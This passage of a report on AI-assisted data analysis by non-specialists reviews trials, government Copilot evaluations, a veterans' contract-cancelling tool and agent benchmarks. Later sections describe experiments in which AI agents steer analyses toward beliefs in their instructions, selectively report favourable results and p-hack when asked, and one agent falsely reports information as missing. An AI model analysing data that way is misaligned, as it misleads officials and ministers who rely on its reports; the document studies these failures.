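One solution is to use only the families who got no help, provided they are otherwise comparable. When the request did not mention the problem, the five newest models wrote suitable code in 23% of child-protection responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. The six older models did so in 0%, 0% and 20%. The employment data came from a famous study, which may explain the higher scores.

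The newest models often described the problem without fixing it. In 57% of the child-protection responses, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the records, but the code did not account for this. Of those 86 responses, 63 stated that the program did not estimate the risk without intervention. An official who copied the predictions into a spreadsheet without reading the whole explanation would have missed the warning.

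Results improved greatly when Zhang and Coston added a plain description of how the service affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions; 448 of 450 responses from the newest models then used a suitable method. A hotline manager may know the service better than a statistician does, and so be well placed to write such a description. But the researchers knew which facts to include. A manager who did not realise that past help distorts the records might describe the hotline in detail without mentioning that help.

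## What happens when non-specialists analyse data with an AI assistant?

An official who analyses data with an AI assistant has to decide what to ask, how much to tell it, whether to believe the answer and when to stop checking. Tests that give a model a ready-made question leave out these decisions. To learn how well people perform with an assistant, researchers have to give them a task and let only some of them use the assistant.

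In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied non-specialists analysing data with an AI assistant at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in spring 2024. The participants were consultants, not officials, but they had much in common with policy advisers. They were highly educated and probably comfortable with Excel, and more than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics.

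### A trial with 487 consultants

The researchers randomly split 986 consultants into two groups. One group used ChatGPT with GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's latest model, after 15 to 20 minutes of training in how to prompt it. The control group had to work without ChatGPT and got similar training in using Google and websites where programmers answer each other's questions. Everyone had up to 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three:

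- *Coding*: write a program in the language Python that cleans and combines two files of sales data, then finds the top five customers in a given period.
- *Statistics*: find the faults in an analysis plan from ChatGPT for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, interpret charts of a model's errors and work out some probabilities.
- *Prediction*: use the results of past international football matches to measure how predictable each match was, as the basis for an investment strategy.

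BCG's data scientists designed the tasks with a research team at OpenAI so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. Forty-four data scientists also did the tasks without AI, and their average score became the benchmark.

| Task | Control group, points below benchmark | ChatGPT group, points below benchmark | Gain from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
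| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

The paper's summary gives 18 points for prediction, which matches a second, slightly higher estimate in its appendix. On coding, the remaining gap between ChatGPT users and data scientists was small enough to be due to chance, but on statistics and prediction the ChatGPT users were clearly worse. ChatGPT users finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner than the control group and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner, but saved no time on statistics.

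Only 487 of the 986 consultants finished both tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. This could have distorted the results if ChatGPT kept weaker participants from giving up. Wiles and colleagues calculated how large the distortion could be and still found gains of at least 47, 19 and 16 points. Six of the eight authors worked for BCG at some point, one worked for OpenAI, and BCG paid Wiles as a consultant, so the team had some interest in a good result. They registered their main measures in advance, which limits how much they could have shaped the result, but they later changed the most important measure.

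### What the scores measured

The researchers changed how they scored the coding task. They had planned to mark each answer right or wrong, but only five people who used ChatGPT named the right five customers, and nobody in the control group did. They instead scored the share of the ten necessary steps that each person got right. On that measure ChatGPT users reached 86% of the benchmark, although only about 3% of the 167 who submitted work had a correct final answer.

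For a department, the original measure is closer to what matters, because one wrong name makes a list of five customers wrong. Some participants may have run out of time, which is less dangerous, since an official is unlikely to send a minister half a list. The benchmark is also an average, so it doesn't show how many data scientists got the list right.

The coding task left out one of the hardest parts of real data analysis, which is deciding how to clean the data. Participants received written rules for dealing with missing, junk and duplicate entries, because the researchers only wanted to test whether they could write working code. In the insulation grant survey, the official did not notice that the software had dropped 300 households. A consultant with a list of cleaning rules would have been much less likely to miss that.

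BCG's own account, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), reports that consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data-cleaning benchmark with ChatGPT and 29% without it. The gain is impressive, but the account adds that consultants often clean data with other software, so they knew what a correct result should look like.

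In the statistics task, ChatGPT helped most with finding errors in the analysis plan, where the gain was 39 points, compared with 19 on questions about charts and 7 on probability. ChatGPT users scored only about 3 points below the data scientists at finding errors, which suggests that an assistant can help a novice criticise an assistant's work.

But the questions showed participants where to look for problems. The trial's *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton* includes a question about which issue makes it necessary to judge the mortgage model by several measures, and which steps of the plan that issue affects. The likely answer is that most of the couples took out a mortgage, which makes accuracy misleading, as in the benefit fraud example. An official whose assistant proposes the same plan gets no hint that anything is wrong with it.

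Prediction was the most open-ended task and the most like an official's work, because participants had to choose a method and decide what the result meant. It had no single right answer, so the researchers measured how close each participant came to the nearest answer from a data scientist. A high score therefore means that a consultant produced roughly what a data scientist would have, not that the prediction about football was correct.

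Complete beginners also gained less from ChatGPT on this task than on any other. Those who had never coded scored 9 points higher with it, but that difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT helped them at all on this task. Competent coders scored 27 points higher with it but were still 20 below the benchmark. The difference between the two groups' gains could also be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that beginners benefit less.

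### Were ChatGPT users led astray?

In its press release, BCG said that people with access to AI were "more likely to be led astray" on the prediction task than those without, which seems to contradict the results. Sack and colleagues make the same claim and explain that ChatGPT was likely to misunderstand the goal when users pasted in the whole task without breaking it up. For instance, it might predict who would win each match when the task was to measure how predictable the match was. Neither text gives the number of people this happened to.

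In principle, ChatGPT could have misled more people and still raised the average score. Suppose that without it, 10 out of 100 people misunderstand the goal and score 20, while the other 90 score 60, for an average of 56. With ChatGPT, 20 people misunderstand the goal and score 20, but the other 80 score 90. The average rises to 76 even though twice as many people misunderstand the goal.

The paper's appendix makes this explanation less likely. If ChatGPT had added a group of very bad answers, its users' scores should have been more spread out than the control group's, as they are in the example. But the published standard errors imply a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 30 points among ChatGPT users and 40 in the control group. ChatGPT users also scored 13 points higher for their method. This is weaker evidence, because the marking scheme gave extra points for machine learning,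 which ChatGPT users were 15 percentage points more likely to choose and apply properly.

BCG may have been describing one way ChatGPT users failed, without checking whether they failed more often. It had reason to expect they would. In its previous experiment, according to Sack and colleagues, consultants relied too much on AI when a task was beyond it and did worse than people who worked alone. The 2024 results don't show that pattern, and the paper is better evidence than the press release. The advice to break a task into parts and state the goal clearly is still sensible.

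### Good answers without understanding

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. The people who had used it did no better overall. They did slightly better on one question and slightly worse on another, and both differences could be due to chance. The test was rough. One question asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, and about nine in ten of the control group already knew the answer.

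Nobody had told the participants there would be a test, and Sack and colleagues point out that people might learn more with practice and a reason to try. The trial therefore doesn't rule out learning statistics from an assistant, but it does show that a good piece of analysis is no longer much evidence that its author understands it. A team leader who asks an official why the forecast uses a particular method may be asking someone who knows no more about the method than before the work began.

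Wiles and colleagues also tested whether using ChatGPT taught people what it could and couldn't do. They showed both groups seven puzzles and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. GPT-4 almost always failed four of them, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses or splitting a restaurant bill. The control group gave it a 65% to 75% chance on these four, while the people who had just spent up to three hours with ChatGPT gave it 70% to 80%.

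Both groups were badly wrong, and using ChatGPT made people slightly worse, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that it could not do alone. ChatGPT users were also more confident about one of the three puzzles that GPT-4 could solve. They seem to have become more optimistic in general, without getting better at telling hard puzzles from easy ones. None of the puzzles was a real statistical analysis, so the results don't show that the same people would have trusted a bad regression.

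It is less clear whether this overconfidence does harm. Consultants who overrated GPT-4 at the start gained somewhat less from using it, but the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Among those who had judged at least four of seven similar puzzles correctly before the tasks, ChatGPT raised prediction scores by about 32 points, compared with 13 for everyone else. This is one of several subgroup comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. If the result holds up, teaching officials where an assistant fails may be more useful than teaching them to write prompts.

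Technical experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true after a piece of code has run. The researchers concluded that the programmers judged the assertions poorly and were overconfident in their judgments.

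### Copilot in two British departments

The British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot tested officials themselves, but with much weaker methods. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences the department gave out for the last three months of 2024, about 70% of them to volunteers. In November the department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and 300 returned usable diaries. They recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot, of which 48 were for data analysis.

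On average, users estimated that Copilot had saved them two hours per data analysis task. The saving fell to 1.7 hours when the evaluators counted time spent on output that nobody used as a loss, and to 0.6 hours when they did the same for tasks that people had taken on only because they had Copilot. Because some officials were doing analyses they would not otherwise have attempted, the total number of wrong analyses could rise.

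People are also poor at estimating how much time AI saves them. In the programming trial that Ashton cites, the developers who turned out to be slower with AI had expected a 24% speed-up. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted 38% to 39%.

To check the diaries, the evaluators watched 11 people work in February and March 2025. Six of them, three with Copilot and three without, analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a slide for senior managers. The other five summarised two reports and wrote an email. A researcher who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the work out of five.

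| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| PowerPoint slide | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summary of reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Email | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate. They made the slide almost eight minutes faster but got much more of it wrong, which is arguably more worrying. A senior manager who saw only the slide would have had no sign of the problem except the numbers.

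With three people in each group, though, one person's score can change these averages a lot. If one Copilot user had scored 5 in Excel instead of 1, the accuracy gap would have disappeared. An average of 1.5 can't come from three whole-number scores, so the marker must have given half marks or left somebody out. The evaluators advise caution and suggest that differences in skill may explain some of the results.

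The six people were not beginners either. The evaluators chose Copilot users from analysis, finance or delivery roles so that inexperience with Excel would not affect the results, and compared them with colleagues in similar jobs. The test is therefore weak evidence about a policy adviser who rarely opens a spreadsheet. It is better evidence against the diaries, which recorded a time saving for data analysis where the observers recorded a loss of four and a half minutes. The department concludes that the observed sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, which is fair for summaries but not for data analysis.

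Checking was patchy too. For 15% of the data analysis tasks in the diaries, users either didn't check Copilot's output or said that the checking wasn't comparable with their usual work. When asked whether Copilot had ever given them false information presented as fact, 22% of respondents said yes and 43% said no, though people who can't recognise a false statement would also say no.

DWP, the benefits department, did a much larger evaluation, surveying 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users in early 2025. It used regression to adjust for differences such as grade, age and type of job. It estimated that users saved 15 minutes a day on data analysis or coding, and an average of 19 minutes across eight routine tasks.

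These estimates may be unreliable because licences went to people who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them, and the department has no figures from before the trial. When the evaluators adjusted for interest in AI, the average saving rose from 11 minutes to 19. They regard the higher figure as more accurate, but since one adjustment changed the result so much, adjusting for a factor that nobody measured might change it again.

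The figures for time saved on individual tasks are also hard to believe. They add up to 155 minutes a day, although only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour. They include 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, a task that took longer with Copilot in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries. The average user also supposedly saved 15 minutes a day on data analysis, which interviewees at DWP seldom mentioned. Users and non-users probably differed in ways that the regression missed.

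DWP didn't test whether anybody's analysis was correct. About 73% of users believed Copilot had improved the quality of their work, but in interviews some described it as weak in Excel, particularly at interpreting complex data and making charts. Both evaluations reported this weakness, and it may be their most reliable finding about data analysis with Copilot at the time.

### An AI tool for cancelling contracts

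In February 2025 President Trump gave American federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals for former members of the armed forces, had 76,000 contracts. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code of an AI tool that helped choose which contracts to cancel, and published its findings about the tool that June.

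The tool's author was Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. He had nearly 15 years of software experience, but no formal training in AI and no background in government or health care. He started work on 17 March and finished the first version the next day, with AI writing some of the code. None of the six government failures described earlier has such a clear record of who built the model and what that person knew.

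The tool sent each contract to a large language model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in a government contract are mostly summary. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the department already had a contract for it. As with the Covid-19 test results, a size limit cut off part of the data, but Lavingia had set this limit himself.

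The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The model sometimes picked an irrelevant number from the page and sometimes read an outdated version of the contract. It didn't need to read the values from the contracts, since the correct ones were in a public database. The error was also easy to spot, because the contracts would have been worth more than $37 billion together, and anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure over a thousand times.

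The assumptions in the prompts were harder to check. ProPublica published a separate analysis of them with comments from experts in AI and government purchasing. The prompts' main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and they contained little information about what else a hospital needs. The model therefore marked internet services for cancellation as "multiple layers removed" from patients. It was also supposed to judge whether prices were reasonable, but it had no information about normal prices.

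Another part of the prompt listed work that the department's own staff could supposedly take over easily, and the model marked more than 500 contracts for that reason. Lavingia acknowledged that the department couldn't hire people to do the work because of a hiring freeze. Reading every page accurately would not have corrected the assumption that staff could take over the work.

Missing information counted against a contract. In one case the model found none of the details it was searching for, treated the contract as one for administrative support and marked it for cancellation. The contract was actually for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. ProPublica also noticed that whenever the prompt corrected for past mistakes, it was because the tool had marked too few contracts. Fixing errors in only one direction is a form of selective reporting, even if the official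 doesn't intend it.

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said he gave the list to the department's employees, that they corrected the wrong values, and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

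Outsiders can't confirm how thorough those reviews were. Employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited them to 255 characters. That doesn't show how people reviewed his list. ProPublica later reported that Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, doubted that the department had done the work needed to show that the cancelled contracts were wasteful. It also reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

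By June the department had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the tool's list. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. The overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused any cancellations, since officials might have chosen the same contracts without it. There is also no evidence that a wrong value led to a cancellation. The case does show that one person can now quickly turn untested assumptions into a judgement on thousands of contracts, and that much then depends on reviewers whose work outsiders can't see.

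### What newer experiments have tested

This evidence all comes from models that companies have since replaced. Current models would probably complete the consultants' coding task with little help, so a beginner today might well get the right five customers. It's less clear how a beginner would do on the prediction task, where the difficulty was understanding the goal. In Zhang and Coston's 2026 tests, even the newest models often wrote unsuitable prediction programs until someone explained how the service worked.

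Wiles and colleagues' participants weren't trying to learn anything, which makes their quiz results hard to interpret. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people tried to teach themselves a technical subject with either a large language model or traditional materials. That is a fairer test of learning, but studying a subject is different from producing an analysis that someone else will rely on.

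*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is the closest match to an official's situation. It compares experts and novices on a data task with AI. The researchers grouped data scientists, software engineers and product managers by their knowledge of data analysis, because job titles are a poor guide to it. They scored each person separately on how much of the task they completed, whether their reasoning was valid and how well they understood the work. Separate scores are an improvement, since the BCG consultants could complete much of an analysis without learning the statistics behind it.

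But the study had only 20 participants. Three of them scored zero for completeness, two of whom never got as far as planning a solution, so the researchers could assess the reasoning of only 17 people. That is too few to detect anything but a very large difference between experts and novices. The BCG trial was so useful because it compared hundreds of people doing the same data analysis with and without an assistant, and none of these newer experiments does that.

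## How reliable are AI agents as analysts, and can they be steered?

An official who gives an AI agent a workbook and a question may never see which tabs it read or which method it chose. How much the official should trust the answer depends on how often agents get such questions right and whether the official's own views can bias the result.

### Questions about whole workbooks

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 70 requests of the kind one colleague sends another. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the requests and prepared a workbook or data file for each. They seldom said where to look. Neither "tab" nor "sheet" appears in 58 of the requests, although one of the workbooks has 60 tabs.

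Each task has a checklist of 3 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, about 11 on average. If the right answer is a list of nine tenancies, one criterion requires all nine and another forbids any others. A separate AI model, which can open the workbook, marks the answer against the checklist. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

The researchers tested 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and gave each one five attempts at every task, with up to an hour per attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median configuration passed 19.3%. With only 70 tasks, the margin of error is wide enough that Gemini's lead could be partly luck. Surge AI, which built the test, still showed the same 20 scores on its *DAYJOB* leaderboard in November 2026.

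Passing every criterion is a demanding standard. An agent with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would pass all of them only 40% of the time (0.92^11). Some of the criteria are also stricter than an official's would be. In one task the answer has to name the sheet that holds a piece of information, so an agent could give the right information and still fail. But for a list or a total, all-or-nothing marking is about right, because a budget that leaves out three tenancies is wrong.

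In one failed attempt, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was asked for a table of tenancies where a rent discount was about to end or the tenant could use a break clause to leave early. It found all six tenancies with discounts about to end and gave the correct rental value for each, but it left out three more that qualified only through a break clause. Those three were on a separate tab called BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them. Everything in the agent's table was correct, so a property manager could have checked each row against the workbook and found nothing wrong.

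In another attempt, GPT 6 Astra recommended two products as ready for production and said the workbook did not show who was handling a pending certification. That information was in a different tab, and it meant that only one of the products was ready. Saying the information was missing is arguably worse than leaving it out, because a reader who believes it doesn't exist has no reason to look for it.

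The test covers known weak spots, because each author started from a workflow in which AI models had already failed, so the scores do not mean that agents get most workbook questions wrong. Only three of the tasks came from government agencies, and their files had 1,015 filled cells between them, too little to support conclusions about government work in particular. The researchers also gave the agents no instructions specific to spreadsheets. They point out that a few lines of code would list every tab, comment and filter in a workbook, which might have prevented all four of the failures they examined.

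Models do much better on an easier test. *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, by Plotly, which sells data-analysis software built on such models, describes a 43-question exam on which no model earned an A until July 2026. By November, four models had answered every question correctly. The two results don't really conflict, because the harder test collects questions that defeated AI, while Plotly's has become too easy to separate the best models. An official's ordinary question is probably somewhere between the two in difficulty, and neither score gives the error rate for it.

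### Finding errors and building models

An official might also ask an agent to check a workbook someone else built. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes 100 tasks of this kind. Finance experts built correct workbooks, then planted errors such as double counting or a reference to the wrong cell. The agent had to find and repair the errors without being told what or where they were. Two other experts independently solved each task, which showed that a person could do it.

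The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired 12 of the 100 workbooks. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired ten, GPT-5.2 eight and Gemini 3.1 Pro seven. The marking was strict here too, since every cell in the finished workbook had to match the experts' version. The workbooks were large, with an average of 21 tabs. On average, over 650 cells in each had to change, because one bad formula can feed into hundreds of others. Opus 4.6 got about half of those cells right on average. A partly repaired workbook may be more dangerous than an untouched one if its owner thinks somebody has checked it.

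These results are getting old. The runs in *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) date from 26 March 2026, and 12% was still the top score on its leaderboard in June. Companies have since released much stronger models. On the test of workplace questions, Gemini 4 Argon passes 38.3% of attempts, compared with 10.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which repaired seven of the workbooks. Today's best agents would very likely beat 12% at finding errors, but it is unclear by how much.

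Newer agents also have trouble building models from scratch. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 agents on building complete financial workbooks, using problems from modelling competitions and a training course. Agents running on Claude Fable 5 did best, closely followed by those on GPT-5.6 Sol, but even these fell short of basic professional standards. Scores dropped sharply once a task needed more than a few linked calculations.

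Checking only the final answer would miss some of the faults they found. In one workbook, an agent had to add up the latest four quarters of earnings but was off by one quarter. The final answer was still right because the quarters were so similar. In a trading simulation of over 1,000 rows, an agent did the calculations outside Excel and pasted in the results as plain numbers. Like other hard-coded values, these would not update if somebody later changed an assumption.

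### The same request, a different answer

A large language model generates text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different code and a different result, whereas conventional software gives the same output for the same input.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyze twelve years of government appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to work out how often departments reappointed the same people, and whether departments that made more appointments had a higher reappointment rate. The instructions were about as detailed as those a manager would give a junior analyst. The researchers tested the models under a range of settings and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

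Attempts with identical instructions and settings often produced different figures, even at a "temperature" of zero, which is meant to make a model pick its most likely words. The output looked fine because it nearly always had the right columns and plausible values.

Most of the differences came from how the data was prepared, before any statistics were run. Some attempts left out a file, and others handled blank department names differently or sorted the records differently, which changed who counted as a first appointment. Suppose a department made 50 appointments in 2020, and 20 of those people had held the post before, so the reappointment rate was 40%. An agent that failed to load some earlier records might count five of those 20 as newcomers and report 30%. When the models' rates differed from a human analyst's, they were nearly always lower.

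The main conclusion varied less between attempts than the rates did. Most attempts reached the same conclusion as the human analyst, that there was no statistically significant link between the number of appointments and the reappointment rate, but a few found a link. An official who asked only once would probably have got the majority answer, but would not have known whether they had.

The study covers one task, and each model had to write a program without running it. Agents can normally run their programs and fix mistakes. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) used a wider range of questions, taking 41 from university statistics courses and asking each one 100 times. GPT-4o gave stable answers to easy questions about preparing data, but on medium-difficulty charts and hard prediction problems it failed about as often as it succeeded. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and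 newer models should fail less often. Still, Cui and Alexander's results, from models released up to early 2026, suggest that answers continue to vary between runs.

A benchmark average doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. An agent could pass 38% of attempts by always succeeding on 27 of 70 tasks and always failing on the rest, or by having a 38% chance of success on every task. In the first case, the agent might give the same wrong answer every time, and repeating the request would only make an official more confident in it. In the second, an official who repeated the request would see the answers disagree.

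### Picking the answer you want

Because an agent's estimates vary, the official can also choose which one to report. Suppose an agent's estimate of the grant's cost is as likely to be above £12 million as below it. If the official asks three times and reports the lowest figure, there is a seven in eight chance that the minister sees a figure below £12 million. The official hasn't changed the data or the question, and any of the three estimates might have been acceptable on its own.

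Selective reporting was a problem in research long before AI. An analyst has to decide which years to include, what to do about missing values, which other factors to adjust for and how to measure the outcome, and there are usually several reasonable answers. In a 2018 study, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not.

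Trying analyses until one gives a significant result is called p-hacking. If a policy has no effect, a single test at the usual threshold still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Different analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it still grows with every attempt.

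Analysts can also produce misleading results without intending to. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem "the garden of forking paths". An analyst may do only one analysis but choose each step after seeing the data, when different data would have led to different choices. Someone who expects a programme to work may look hard for mistakes after a disappointing result but stop checking after a pleasing one.

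### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a belief alone can steer an agent's analysis. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree:

- whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state
- whether coffee is good for health
- whether social media harms teenagers' mental health
- whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

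For each question, the study used short descriptions of two researchers with opposing views, such as one who thought immigration weakened support for welfare and one who thought it strengthened it. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same data and question. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously and use its best statistical judgement, and none was asked for a particular result.

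Each agent did ten rounds of ten analyses, looking at the results of each round before deciding what to try next. It then chose one of the 100 analyses to report. The researchers ran 20 agents for each of the eight descriptions, 160 in all.

On all four questions, the agents' reported results leaned towards the beliefs in their instructions. On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with people, because 42 research teams with known views on immigration had already analysed the same survey data. The effects reported by pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by an average of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points in support for welfare for every extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The gap between the two sets of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams.

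The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents still disagreed, with a gap of 0.008, which can only have come from their choices. Results were similar when the researchers used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 instead, and when they specified in advance which quantity the agents had to estimate.

The agents were much more partisan than the human teams in one respect. Their gap in statistical significance, measured by dividing each estimate by its margin of error, was nearly ten times as large. A reader looking for the words "statistically significant" would therefore have seen sharper disagreement among the agents than among the researchers.

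### How the gap opened

Miao and colleagues recorded every analysis, so they could see where the two sides diverged. The two sides barely differed in the first round. The gap grew with each round as the agents explored different options, and grew again when each agent chose which result to report.

For example, a researcher can reasonably measure immigration by how many immigrants live in a country or by how many arrive in a given period. Analyses that counted immigrants living in the country mostly suggested that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those that counted arrivals mostly suggested the opposite. The pro-immigration agents were more likely to count arrivals.

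The agents' notes show the same habit. Two agents with opposing beliefs ran a simple regression and got nearly the same small negative result. One recorded it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The other, whose belief the result contradicted, raised a reasonable objection: it attributed the result to differences between countries and moved on to a more complicated model.

Most of the reports passed review. An AI reviewer checked for methodological errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged each of 40 randomly chosen analyses, without knowing that AI had produced them. A majority passed 31 of them (78%). Reports from the two sides were about equally likely to pass the AI review.

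These pass rates are less reassuring about quality than they look. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, roughly what a published paper would contain, but not the code or the other 99 attempts. The reports had also already been revised after criticism from other AI agents. The human reviewers often disagreed, and on average a single reviewer passed 69% of the analyses. If specialists can't detect the selection from a summary of the method, a private secretary who sees only a paragraph in a minister's briefing is very unlikely to.

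Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. An official could get ten complete sets of analyses for less than $17, with a plausible written reason for every choice. When people did this work themselves, the labour involved helped discourage them from trying 100 versions.

### How unusual is this result?

Miao and colleagues propose a number called the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to show whether a reported result is typical of what other reasonable analyses would have found. To calculate it, researchers collect many acceptable analyses of the same data and count how many gave a result at least as far out in the same direction:

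m = 2 × share of acceptable analyses at least as extreme as the reported one

The doubling allows for the possibility that the result could have been extreme in either direction.

Suppose agents produce 200 acceptable estimates of the insulation grant's cost, and only four are £9 million or lower. The m-value of a £9 million estimate is 2 × 4 ÷ 200, or 4%. If 90 of the 200 are £12 million or lower, the m-value of £12 million is 90%. The minister would learn from the 4% that £9 million is near the low end of the acceptable estimates.

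A p-value measures how often new data, analysed with the same method, would give a result this extreme if there were no effect. The m-value measures how often other reasonable methods would give a result this extreme from the same data. A result can look solid because its p-value is tiny, even when most other ways of analysing the same data lead to a different conclusion.

For the immigration question, agents with positive, negative and neutral beliefs produced 4,392 analyses that passed review, at a cost of about $100. The estimated effect was negative in about 71% of them. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, a range about 2.8 times as wide as the usual confidence interval from one analysis. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the choice of method, which an ordinary confidence interval leaves out.

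The researchers also calculated m-values for the analyses that the human teams had reported. If those analyses had been typical, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It may be, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents' analyses used, and some may look extreme only for that reason.

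A low m-value also doesn't make a result wrong. In the job-training example, the programme areas were already improving faster before the programme began. If 98 of 100 agents ignored this and reported a gain of 4 points, and two allowed for it and reported 2 points, the more careful answer would have an m-value of 4%. Review is supposed to remove the flawed analyses first, but an AI reviewer may miss the same problem the agents missed. The m-value measures how far a result is from the agents' results, so it depends on which agents are used. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set of agents with a different company's model, the new set classified 93% of the human results the same way.

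### A hint or an instruction?

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that a belief on its own had much less effect. They ran 4,946 analyses with four older models on three questions, including the one about red cards. Another question used data from the programming trial that Ashton cites. They wrote five versions of the instructions. The first was neutral, the second called the hypothesis plausible and the third called it implausible. The fourth asked the agent to look, within normal practice, for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking.

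The share of agents that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the question, with the version that encouraged p-hacking than with the sceptical one. The difference between "implausible" and "plausible" was modest. Miao and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which agents likewise inflated their results when told to but changed them only a little in response to a hint.

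An AI auditor with the full record of each agent's work caught many of the worst cases. It rejected over half of the analyses from agents told to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. The audit narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Miao and colleagues made every agent try 100 analyses in rounds of ten and look at the results after each round. In the first round, beliefs made almost no difference, much as Bertran and colleagues would have predicted. Most likely, a belief matters when the agent has many chances to act on it. However, the experiments also used different models, questions and wording, and neither team varied the number of rounds to test this explanation.

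If that explanation is right, an official who mentions once that the minister expects the scheme to work has probably not distorted the answer much. But one who replies to each result with "are you sure?" or "try it another way", and stops when the answer looks right, is running the same kind of search as Miao and colleagues' agents.

### Do officials read data to fit their views?

To steer an agent, an official has to prefer one answer over another, and some evidence suggests that policy professionals' preferences affect how they read numbers. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri ran experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's former Department for International Development. Some staff saw a table of figures about a skin cream, and others saw the same figures presented as evidence about minimum wages and poverty. Those who saw the minimum wage version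 read the table less accurately, and their mistakes tended to agree with their political views.

Such tables are easy to misread. Suppose poverty fell in 60 of 80 districts with a minimum wage and in 30 of 35 districts without one. A supporter of the minimum wage may notice that 60 is twice 30 and stop there. But the rates are 75% and 86%, so poverty fell in a larger share of the districts without a minimum wage. An agent would easily calculate both rates, so it could protect an official from this mistake. It would be less help to an official who saw the rates, disliked them and asked for another analysis.

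The evidence is mixed on whether researchers' views shape their results. The 42 teams in the immigration study reported results that matched their politics. But Bertran and colleagues point out that in two large studies, including an earlier report on the same immigration project, researchers' stated expectations had little connection with their results. Both findings may be right, since a person's opinion of immigration is not the same as a prediction about what survey data will show.

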